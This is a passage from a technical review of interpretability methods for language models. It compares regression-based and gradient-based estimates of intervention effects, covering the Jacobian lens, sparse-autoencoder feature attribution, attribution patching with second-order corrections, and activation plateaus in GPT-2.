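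The gain from injecting noise also depends on which variable the output is regressed on. If a researcher adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the two-point states but regresses the output on the whole disturbed state h + σε, the slope is (1 + 6σ² + 3σ⁴)/(1 + σ²), or about 1.05, because most of the variation in the disturbed state is still the natural variation between prompts. To get 3.03, the researcher has to regress on the injected noise σε alone.

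### What natural activations leave undetermined

Guo and colleagues ask whether any statistic computed from natural activations and outputs could settle the effect of an intervention. Let V be the span of all differences between natural states, and let ζ be a vector perpendicular to V. For a fixed natural state x₁, the functions

F(x) and F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

take the same value at every natural state, because x − x₁ lies in V and ζ is perpendicular to it. Correlations, probe coefficients and significance tests are therefore identical for both functions. A displacement u, however, has an effect that differs between them by u·ζ. If u lies partly outside V, a suitable choice of ζ makes the effect any number at all, positive or negative.

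Assuming that F is smooth or gently curved doesn't help, because the added term is linear. The proof does require that adding a linear term to any possible function gives another possible function, and the class is narrower for someone who has the network's weights. The proof also matters less when natural states vary in every direction, since V is then the whole space. Often the limitation is the finite sample. Guo and colleagues group their evaluation prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts per group, so the observed V has at most 10 dimensions. In the median case, nearly all of the length of the displacement they study lies outside the observed V.

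Injected noise does not have this limitation, because d draws span the whole state space even at a single prompt. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues point out that if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the data, nobody can test whether one varies without the other.

### The measured gap for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often choose sparse-autoencoder features by how well their activity tracks a behaviour, then intervene on them. They may steer, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the state, or ablate, which means setting the feature's activity to zero. Guo and colleagues compare two predictions of the result. One multiplies a regression slope by the average displacement. The other, which they call the attribution, is the first-order effect, the product of displacement and gradient averaged over prompts. They prove that the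 difference splits exactly:

prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

The Stein residual is the slope across prompts minus the average derivative, which is 1 − 3 = −2 in the cubic example. The omitted-variable term is the contribution of other coordinates that usually move with the one in the regression but that the intervention does not change. In the example with h and z, it accounts for the whole gap of 1.6 between 0.6 and −1.

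The covariance appears when the size of the displacement depends on the prompt, as in ablation. Suppose h is 0 or 2 with equal probability and F(h) = h²/4. Setting h to zero moves it by 0 or −2, and the slopes at those starting points are 0 and 1. The attribution, which is the average first-order effect, is therefore −1, while the average displacement times the average slope is −0.5. The true change in output also averages −0.5, so the regression prediction is right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. Regression works here because ablation moves h between two natural values that the regression line fits exactly, whereas a displacement of 2 is too large for a first-order approximation of this function.

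The gap was large in trained models. Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one sparse autoencoder each and tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. For features selected by a statistical importance method, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression slope, depending on the model. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each similar in size to the slope.

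They also steered with small steps along features chosen for their large regression slopes. The measured response matched the attribution to within about 0.1% in the median, but was only 0.25% to 0.76% of the regression slope. When they ablated single features and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17–35%.

The regression in these tests was weak because it used only one number, the state's component along the feature's direction at the final token. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and on three of the models the regression predicted almost no change for about a third of the features, even though their attributions were not negligible. Nearly all of those features never fire at the final token, so the regression left out the positions where the ablation acted. Averaging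 over positions fixed most of this problem but still overstated the effects in aggregate. The gradient also has limits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's largest observed activity, the response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for most features.

The choice of statistic also affects which features look important. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by the importance method hardly changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results. In their broader comparison on new prompts, sets of features chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by regression slope in all four models, but larger effects than sets chosen by the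 importance method in only three.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a different use of linear maps. It turns an internal state into a list of tokens using an average of causal maps instead of a regression. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into a score for each token. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the state of an earlier layer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, whose states use different coordinates.

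The Jacobian lens first carries the state forward with an average Jacobian. For layer ℓ, with t the position of the state and t′ the same or a later position in the final layer,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

The average runs over prompts and over both positions. The function norm rescales its input, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses averaging to separate a general disposition to say a token from the effect of one particular context.

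Researchers compute J_ℓ with backward passes rather than interventions. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses 1,000 prompts of up to 64 tokens. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses random Gaussian vectors, but at the output. One backward pass per vector c returns g = Jᵀc for every earlier position, and the average of gcᵀ converges to the average of Jᵀ. This mirrors the cross-moment estimator, but because the method doesn't perturb the state, it estimates an average of J rather than of J_σ.

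The lens multiplies J_ℓ by the entire state h, but a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes. It is therefore unclear why J_ℓh should resemble the model's upcoming output.

### The average Jacobian as a regression slope

In August 2026 Yan and colleagues proposed an answer. They treat the average of the present and later final-layer states as a function f of h. If h is Gaussian over the whole population of states, with mean μ and covariance Σ, then the average Jacobian E[J(h)] equals W, the least-squares slope of f(h) on h. Agarwal and colleagues proved this equality for noisy copies of one input, and Yan and colleagues apply it to natural states. The lens would then approximate the best linear readout of future states.

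For other smooth densities they derive the difference. Let r(h) be the gradient of the log density minus what that gradient would be for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Then

W − E[J(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) · r(h)ᵀ].

The right side is zero if h is Gaussian. It is also zero if f is linear, whatever the distribution, so a gap requires both curvature and non-Gaussian states. (The two-point cubic example has no density, so this formula does not cover it.)

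Even when the states are exactly Gaussian, the equality between the regression slope and the average derivative requires the later states to depend on h alone. This condition is hard to meet in a language model, where later states also depend on the states at other token positions. In the example with y = 2z − h, both variables are Gaussian, but the average derivative with respect to h is −1 and the regression slope is 0.6. The equality holds if h stands for the states at all positions together. If h is the state at one position, the omitted-variable term of Guo and colleagues remains.

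The best linear predictor also includes an intercept, E[f(h)] − Wμ, which the lens leaves out. If the states or outputs have large means, the lens's readout can be inaccurate even when the slopes are equal.

Yan and colleagues tested the account on the language model Qwen3-8B. They report that the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states both shrink as the chosen layer gets closer to the output, and they suggest that this explains the lens's poor performance in early layers. They combine the errors by adding the squared prediction error of the best linear fit to the squared Frobenius norm of D = W − E[J(h)], which is questionable because the two quantities have different units. The extra prediction error from using the average Jacobian is tr(DΣDᵀ), which equals the squared norm only when Σ is the identity. The trend across layers may well remain after this correction, but the reported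 match between predicted and measured error is weaker evidence than it appears.

### The objection from heavy tails

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the regression account because it relies on the Gaussian form of Stein's identity, whereas transformer hidden states have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They cite earlier studies for the heavy tails and do not measure how far the regression slope is from the average Jacobian.

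The slope of 100 in the cubic table shows that heavy tails can matter a great deal. But that table is for a strongly curved function, and the formula of Yan and colleagues gives no gap for a linear one. So the objection rules out exact equality but doesn't show how bad the approximation is. Guo and colleagues made the closest measurement. Their Stein residual is the error from using a regression slope in place of the average gradient, and its median size was 58% to 92% of the slope for the features selected by the importance method. They ran each regression on a very small group of similar prompts and along one direction at a time, so a regression over a large body of text could have a smaller error.

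The average Jacobian is the average first-order causal response to moving the state, whatever distribution the states have. The randomised design estimates the same quantity when σ is small, because it needs only the injected noise to be Gaussian.

### When an average hides the effects

An average over states still differs from the map at any one of them. Suppose moving the state along v raises an output by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. In the average map, v has no effect on the output, even though moving along v changes the output in every context. This could happen if an earlier word such as "not" reverses how the model uses a feature.

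Ostrow and colleagues make this precise. For a direction v of length 1, they prove that the length of the average response is a product of three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average length of the individual responses. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging over later token positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of the remaining length that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. The leading singular direction of the lens is thus the one with the largest product a(v)ρ_τρ_c. It need not have the strongest effects or be a direction in which natural states vary much. Such a direction can provably account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance of the activations.

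They tested the formula on two-layer transformers trained on sequences generated by hidden variables. In one experiment, a "key" symbol sometimes reversed the meaning of the next observation. The key reversed one variable half the time, another an eighth of the time and a third never. The lens ranked the three in the predicted order, with the most frequently reversed last. But that variable's context coherence was much higher than zero, its value in the optimal Bayesian calculation. The transformers had apparently learned to process the reversal in a way that depended less on context than the theory assumed.

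Averaging can also change the pattern of singular values. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) each scale one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average, with entries (0.55, 0.55), scales both directions equally. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 exact Jacobians in each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts that ranged from Swahili encyclopedia articles to recipes. In their plots, the mean Jacobian's singular values and directions differ from those of the individual Jacobians. This comparison is visual, and they measured the coherences only in the toy models.

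The average of JᵀJ, which Sarkar and Deka use to define causal dimensionality, avoids the cancellation. *JLD* (2026) applies it to a vision network and keeps the 64 leading eigenvectors of the resulting 384-by-384 matrix. This average preserves how strongly each input direction affects the output, but not the sign of the effect or which output changes.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues use the plain average to divide the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B state into 1,536 "live" directions with large average effects and 768 "quiet" ones. They caution that quiet directions may still matter in some contexts. Projecting states onto the live directions improved results on one benchmark of feature quality, so the average carries useful information.

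Strong responses can also dominate an average. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Rebuilding the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs raised its score for finding intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, while using only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5.

Random interventions can estimate the average map or the map at a single prompt, depending on how the researcher divides the runs among prompts. One fresh draw at each of N prompts estimates only the average map. If the mean squared size of the individual maps is ten times the squared size of their average, the cross-moment estimator needs about ten times as many draws as the earlier (d + 1)/N formula implies.

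The same runs can show whether the maps differ substantially between prompts. For small noise, the average of ‖Δ‖²/σ² estimates the mean of ‖J‖_F² over prompts, whose terms cannot cancel because they are never negative. If this estimate is much larger than the squared norm of the average map, after correcting that norm for sampling error, the maps must differ substantially. Finding out how they differ requires repeated draws at individual states.

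## Where gradients mislead, and where they are the better tool

An exact gradient of one output takes a single backward pass, while random interventions on a state with 768 entries need thousands of forward runs to estimate it within 10%. Researchers who still avoid gradients do so for one of three reasons. The software may not provide a gradient. The gradient may be uninformative because the network has thresholds or flat regions near h. Or the gradient may be correct for tiny displacements but wrong for the larger displacement being studied. Injected noise solves the first problem, solves the second only if the noise is strong enough, and mostly does not solve the third.

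### When there is no gradient to compute

Backpropagation needs software that stores the intermediate results of a forward run and has a derivative rule for every operation. Programs built only to run trained models often lack both. This is the clearest case for using random interventions, which only require the researcher to overwrite h and read the outputs. Even then, anyone who has the weights can usually load them into software that computes derivatives. Random interventions don't work on a commercial service that returns text and hides its internal states, because outsiders can't add noise to those states.

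Text generation raises a different obstacle. A model that writes several tokens picks each one at random according to its probabilities, and later steps take that token as input. Backpropagation can't pass through the pick, because a tiny change in the probabilities almost never changes which token comes out. The average outcome over many generations does change smoothly, however. If the model produces text k with probability pₖ(h), and that text leads to outcome Gₖ, then the gradient of the average outcome is

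Σₖ Gₖ ∇pₖ = E[G · ∇ log p].

This is the score-function estimator, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The researcher generates many texts, multiplies the gradient of each text's log-probability by that text's outcome, and averages the results.

Random interventions also estimate the slope of the average outcome, but sampling the outcome adds a lot of noise. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the model picks "yes" and 0 otherwise, and the probability of "yes" is a logistic function of a single coordinate h, with slope 0.25 at h = 0. With σ = 0.1, a cross-moment estimate needs about 20,000 antithetic pairs to get within 10% of that slope. If both runs in a pair use the same random numbers for sampling, their outcomes differ only when the injected noise changes the choice, and about 3,100 pairs are enough. The score-function estimator needs about 100 generations for the same accuracy, each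 with a backward pass. In this example the researcher could also read the probability of "yes" directly and differentiate it, without sampling.

### Thresholds and flat regions

Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring ones. The gradient describes how the output responds while the choice of experts stays the same, so it doesn't capture the effect of switching experts.

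Whether noise reveals the effect of switching experts depends on the router's margin. Suppose the chosen expert leads the next one by 0.5, and the difference between their routing weight vectors has length 2. Noise of scale σ then gives the lead a standard deviation of 2σ. At σ = 0.05, a switch requires a five-standard-deviation change, which occurs in fewer than one in three million runs, so the estimate will almost certainly agree with the gradient. At σ = 0.25, about 16% of runs switch. If a switch changes the output by 1, the jump adds a component of length 0.97 to the smoothed Jacobian, compared with 0.00003 at σ = 0.05.

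Averaging exact gradients over the same noise would miss the jump at either scale, as it does for the earlier hard step. A researcher who knows where the router is can do better than either method by switching it to the other expert and measuring the result in one run.

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory, and only some forms of it make gradients misleading. Rounding only the weights leaves the rest of the computation smooth, so backpropagation gives the correct gradient of the rounded network. If the network also rounds its activations as it runs, each rounding operation, and everything computed through it, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Training software commonly uses the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it changed nothing during the backward pass. The result is usable, but it is the gradient of a different computation. Noise can recover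 the underlying slope if it moves the rounded quantity by at least about half a rounding step, the same limit that applied to low-precision arithmetic. Weaker noise usually gives an estimate of zero.

Saturation is more common, because every transformer has attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. To compute the weights, it scores each token by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector, then applies softmax to the scores. With two tokens, the weight on the first is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If that difference is 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. If an intervention on a key changes the difference from 8 to −8, the weight falls by 0.999, but a linear estimate from the gradient at 8 gives a fall of only 0.005.

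Weak noise doesn't help here. Noise that makes the score difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a smoothed slope of 0.0004, hardly more than the gradient. Raising the standard deviation to 4 increases the smoothed slope to about 0.017, which still predicts only about a quarter of the true change. Noise that strong would also disturb everything else that reads the same state.

### Attribution patching

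Activation patching requires a separate forward run for every component it tests. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one linear approximation. If M is the output metric, a is a component's activation and a + δ is its value on the other prompt, then

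M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

The left side is the result of activation patching, and the right side is the Jacobian applied to a known displacement δ. Two forward runs give δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested this approximation on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They worried mainly about important components with estimates near zero, because a researcher who patches only the top candidates directly would never check them. Overestimates do little harm, since direct patching reveals the false candidates and the researcher can discard them.

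Saturated attention caused some of these misses. The remedy was to recompute the attention weights exactly after patching a query or key, and to use the gradient only from the weights onwards. In the example above, the calculation would start from the true change of −0.999. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward runs. On Pythia-12B, with a prompt asking which country a city is in, this correction removed most of the large misses among attention components.

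The other cause was cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but a gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 11% gives an estimate of about zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. It corrected three large misses among the neurons of Pythia-12B. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct effect. The method helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because a near-perfect cancellation on one pair rarely recurs on another.

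The same experiments included a randomised alternative to attribution patching that resembles the methods of this report. It patches a random subset of components in each run and estimates a component's effect as the mean output change in runs that patch it minus the mean in runs that don't. Attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward runs, on single prompt pairs and on larger sets. The random patches are all-or-nothing and move each component to its value on another prompt, so this result doesn't directly compare gradients with Gaussian noise. After the gradient has picked out the leading candidates, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect that the gradient missed.

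### The second-order correction

The error of attribution patching comes from curvature, which a longer Taylor expansion can capture:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. For M(a) = a³ at a = 1 and δ = 0.5, the true change is 2.375. The gradient predicts 1.5, the second-order term adds 0.75, and the remainder is 0.125. Software can calculate the second-order term without building H. It computes the gradient g, then differentiates the single number g · δ in one more backward pass to get Hδ.

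Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, applied this correction to models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They first tried a simpler method based on the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, but its errors exceeded 750%. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

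For large displacements, they also split δ into several equal steps and recalculated the gradient and the correction at each one. With K steps, the remainder shrinks by a factor of about K². In the cubic example, five steps reduce the error from 0.125 to 0.005.

The table gives some of their results for attention heads. The IOI task asks the model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other prompt swaps the names. The Greater-Than task asks for a year later than a given one, and the factual task asks for a fact. For these two tasks, the other prompt has a random token in one position. The error is the mean absolute error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient at points along the path from a to a + δ (10 points here)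 and multiplies the average by δ.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4 | 0.6 | not run | not run |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
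| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Zhang and Wang write that the one-step correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%. In their comparison of 14 model–task pairs, only one reduction is that large. In 12 others, the reduction ranges from about 4% to 62%. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, the error more than doubles because the displacement is too large for a single quadratic step.

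On the factual task, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction agree closely with each other but remain far from the result of activation patching. This is also strange. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average gradient along the whole path, multiplied by δ, equals the true effect exactly, so both methods must converge to the patching result with enough steps. The cause could be an abrupt change that falls between the steps of both methods, or a mismatch between what the code patches and what it differentiates.

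The method also provides a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. When the score is near 1, curvature may change the estimate's size or even its sign. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half scored above 0.3. But 40% of all components scored above 0.3, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

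The score worked as intended for head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2. On the IOI task, activation patching ranks this head 7th, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranks it 27th. The score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

It is less clear when to use the correction. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the one-step version and ten for the five-step version. Patching the head directly takes one forward run and has no approximation error. They recommend calculating the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones, which they report achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score already contains the second-order term, so calculating it for every component already includes the work of the one-step correction. Correcting only the flagged components would save computation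 only for the multi-step version.

Random interventions would not have avoided these errors either. For a quadratic function, J_σ equals J, so the smoothed map omits ½δᵀHδ just as the gradient does.

### Shattered gradients

The usual argument for smoothing, that a derivative may fluctuate too sharply for its value at one point to mean much, is easy to illustrate in one dimension:

F(h) = h + 0.01 · sin(1000h).

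This function stays within 0.01 of a straight line of slope 1, but its derivative varies between −9 and 11. Smoothing with noise works well on this kind of function. At σ = 0.01, the smoothed slope is 1 to more than 15 decimal places. Forward runs are also more efficient than derivatives for estimating this slope. Least squares with an intercept gets within 10% after about 50 runs, while averaging exact derivatives at noisy points takes about 5,000 because the individual derivatives vary so widely.

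Trained language models may not behave like this. In 2017, Balduzzi and colleagues described "shattered" gradients in deep networks with random weights, and found that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. Transformers have such connections around every attention and feedforward block.

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) cite shattering as a reason to distrust ordinary gradients but do not measure it. Their method looks for a small set of neurons in the attention heads where adding a fixed amount to each makes the model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. They choose an initial set using gradients modified by layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules that change how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations. They then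 refine the set and the amounts by repeatedly recalculating the effects at the new state.

The next table shows average accuracy with 64 neurons. The answer appears in the prompt in the extractive tasks, while the model has to supply it in the abstractive tasks. The first two columns differ only in the kind of gradient used to select the neurons.

| Model and tasks | Ordinary gradient | Modified gradient | Modified and refined |
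|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, abstractive | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3, abstractive | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3, abstractive | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2, extractive | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3, extractive | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, extractive | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The modified gradient helps less consistently than Ernst and colleagues conclude. With 64 neurons, it improves accuracy in three cases and lowers it in three, though the two large differences are both improvements. With a few thousand neurons, it does better in four of the six. Refinement helps much more, and in every case. Part of that gain may come from setting each neuron's amount separately, since the unrefined versions scale all neurons by one common factor.

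A close analysis of the French task in Llama 3.2 suggests why a single gradient is not enough. Among the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit, some lowered the score of the correct answer, and the best amount to add to one neuron depended on the amount added to another. These failures occurred for finite changes, with the modified gradient.

### Frozen coefficients are not derivatives

The modified gradients estimate something other than the local slope. Many modern networks use the activation function SiLU, also called Swish, which multiplies its input by a logistic function of the same input:

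SiLU(h) = h · s(h), where s(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ).

For such functions, Ernst and colleagues' rule treats the coefficient s(h) as a constant, which is 0.88 at h = 2. The derivative is s(h) + h·s(h)(1 − s(h)), or 1.09, because moving h also changes the coefficient. Raising h from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109, as the derivative predicts, while the frozen coefficient predicts 0.088. Estimates from random interventions with small noise also converge to 1.09.

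The frozen coefficient is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve, so it correctly predicts the effect of setting h to zero but not the effect of a small change in h. Setting h to zero lowers the output by 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, while the derivative predicts a fall of 2.18.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025, workshop paper) freezes such coefficients throughout whole models. Many language models consist of operations of the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Normalisation divides x by a number calculated from x, and attention multiplies a linear function of x by weights calculated from x. Freezing every A(x) at its value for one prompt turns the network into a linear function of the token vectors. Multiplying the resulting "detached" Jacobian by the input reproduces the model's final vector with a relative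 error below 10⁻¹³, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce it.

That is no fault of the ordinary Jacobian, which describes changes in the output and not the output itself. Golden states that the detached version is accurate only at the chosen input and not in its neighbourhood. Two of its parts illustrate the gap:

- If x grows by 1%, a normalisation layer's output hardly changes, because the layer divides the growth out again. The frozen version predicts growth of 1%.
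- If a displacement affects only where the model attends, and not the information it reads there, then frozen attention weights give it no effect at all.

Exact reconstruction also does not determine a unique matrix, because infinitely many matrices map a single input vector x to its output y, including yxᵀ/‖x‖². The detached Jacobian may still be an informative choice among them, because it follows the network's structure. Its singular vectors decode into words related to the prompt and to plausible continuations. But random interventions need not reproduce it, and a disagreement between the two does not by itself mean that either is wrong.

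*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that the average squared derivative of a predicted log-probability identifies which past variables directly cause which later ones in a time series. The proof assumes, among other things, that no variable affects another instantly and that the model's window covers every relevant delay. In the experiments, which replace the derivative with relevance scores to reduce noise, the transformers recover simulated causal graphs well. However, the theorem concerns ordinary derivatives, and a relevance score can be non-zero where the derivative is zero.

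### What exact derivatives cost

When software can differentiate the network and the response is smooth, derivatives are preferable mainly because they need fewer passes. The next table gives the number of passes needed for the whole Jacobian of a state with 768 entries. The last column uses the earlier least-squares figures for an error of 10% when the linear map explains 95% of the variance.

| Measured outputs | Backward passes | Forward-mode passes | Random interventions |
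|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one score) | 1 | 768 | about 4,600 |
| 10 scores | 10 | 768 | about 4,600 |
| 768 (a later state) | 768 | 768 | about 4,600 |
| 50,257 (every token score in GPT-2) | 50,257 | 768 | about 4,600 |

The number of random interventions doesn't depend on the number of outputs, because every run measures all of them. But it is never lower than the number of passes required by whichever exact method needs fewer, since even a perfectly linear map requires 768 runs. The columns count different kinds of passes. A forward-mode pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a plain run, and a backward pass needs memory for intermediate results, which limits how many can run at once.

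*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for one example on a single graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds. The backward pass was fast partly because it calculated derivatives only for the input vectors, not the model's weights. Even full Jacobian matrices can be practical to compute. Golden computed the complete detached Jacobians for an eight-token prompt in about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B, which represents each token as a vector with 3,072 entries.

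One backward pass also gives the gradient at every token position. Liu and colleagues use this to rank the tokens of a prompt by their influence on a prediction. Doing the same with random interventions would require adding noise at all positions. For a prompt of 100 tokens with 768 entries per token, the disturbed state has 76,800 entries, so least squares would need at least that many runs.

A Jacobian-vector product gives the local linear response to a perturbation in a single chosen direction without sampling error and, unlike a finite difference, it doesn't require choosing a step size.

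Gradients are often the better tool even when the target is J_σ. For a smooth F with one output, the researcher can average exact gradients over noisy copies of h, as SmoothGrad does with inputs. Each draw gives all 768 entries of the row, whereas an output difference gives a single number about it. The error in each draw depends only on how much the gradient varies across the noise. The exceptions are functions with the jumps or extremely rapid wiggles described above.

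### Measured agreement between perturbations and gradients

The closest comparison in language models is the steering test by Guo and colleagues described earlier, where the response to small steps differed from the gradient by a median of about 0.1%. In *Causality–Δ*, Rezvan, Gille and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn random vectors into images. They perturbed the starting vector along Gaussian directions and compared the finite differences with exact Jacobian-vector products at different step sizes. They show this comparison only as plots.

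For a two-dimensional problem with a known Jacobian, Rezvan and colleagues report that the average difference between the numerical and exact Jacobians ranged from 0.058 to 0.289 over the course of the transformation. The relative error cannot be calculated from these figures without the size of the Jacobians. The middle values occur at the stage where the target's clusters overlap and the map bends most.

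Gradient estimates agree less closely with the true effects when the displacement is large, but they preserve the ranking of effects better than their sizes. On GPT-2's IOI task, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching identified 19 of the 20 most important heads, although its error for the top five was 18%. Across all heads, the Kendall rank correlation between the estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B's factual task, which is high for a task with an error of 52%.

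Liu and colleagues tested an even larger change, replacing whole tokens with zero vectors. They ranked the tokens of 1,000 passages by the length of the gradient of the correct next token's score, replaced the top 5%, 10% or 20%, and measured how much the correct token's log-probability fell. In six models and two kinds of text, the combined fall was 3 to 6 times as large as for randomly chosen tokens. Integrated gradients, which need several backward passes, did better than the single gradient in only five of the twelve comparisons. So a local derivative can be a good guide to which tokens matter when they are removed entirely, but this test did not compare the predicted size of the effect with the measured size.

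## How trained language models respond to random perturbations

Researchers have tested how far a trained language model's state can move before the response stops being linear, which the formulas so far do not determine. They move the state by measured distances and usually find that the output changes little even when a natural state is displaced far in a random direction, but changes quickly beyond that.

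### The 2024 experiments on GPT-2

The early experiments, from 2024, used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 768 entries per state. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of ten-token texts. They started from either natural states or artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural states. They mainly measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones.

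In one version, they rotated the state towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. When they started from natural states, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached 40°, a flat stretch they call an activation plateau. It rose immediately when they started from artificial states.

Part of this flatness comes from the measure. For a small displacement δ, with J the map to the token scores and p the original probabilities,

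KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) (Jδ).

Doubling a small displacement quadruples the KL divergence even if the scores respond linearly, so every curve of KL divergence against displacement starts flat. The contrast between natural and artificial states is better evidence of a plateau than this flat start, because the same measure applies to both kinds of state.

Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for signs of computation in superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Each active feature would then cause slight false activity in others, so the network would need to suppress small disturbances. A simpler explanation for the plateaus is that any model that predicts well must be insensitive to many small variations in its input, and if it reads information along particular directions, a random displacement has only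 a small component along each. Heimersheim acknowledges that the plateaus may show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

In a second experiment, moving a natural state towards another natural state changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one, and isotropic directions had much less effect than either. Heimersheim later lost confidence in the difference between natural and artificial targets because of follow-up work on a much larger sample.

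In that follow-up, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed every token position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in all. They added displacements of length 0 to 101 to the states entering layer 6, halfway through the model. They recorded the average KL divergence and the average distance between the original and perturbed states after the last layer.

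The earlier directions had a flaw. A direction from the original state x to another state y is y − x, so following it also removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two unrelated states instead. Directions made from two natural states then had almost the same average effect as directions made from two artificial states with the natural covariance. Both had clearly more effect than isotropic directions. (Removing part of x cannot explain the earlier results from rotations, where only the part of a direction perpendicular to x matters.)

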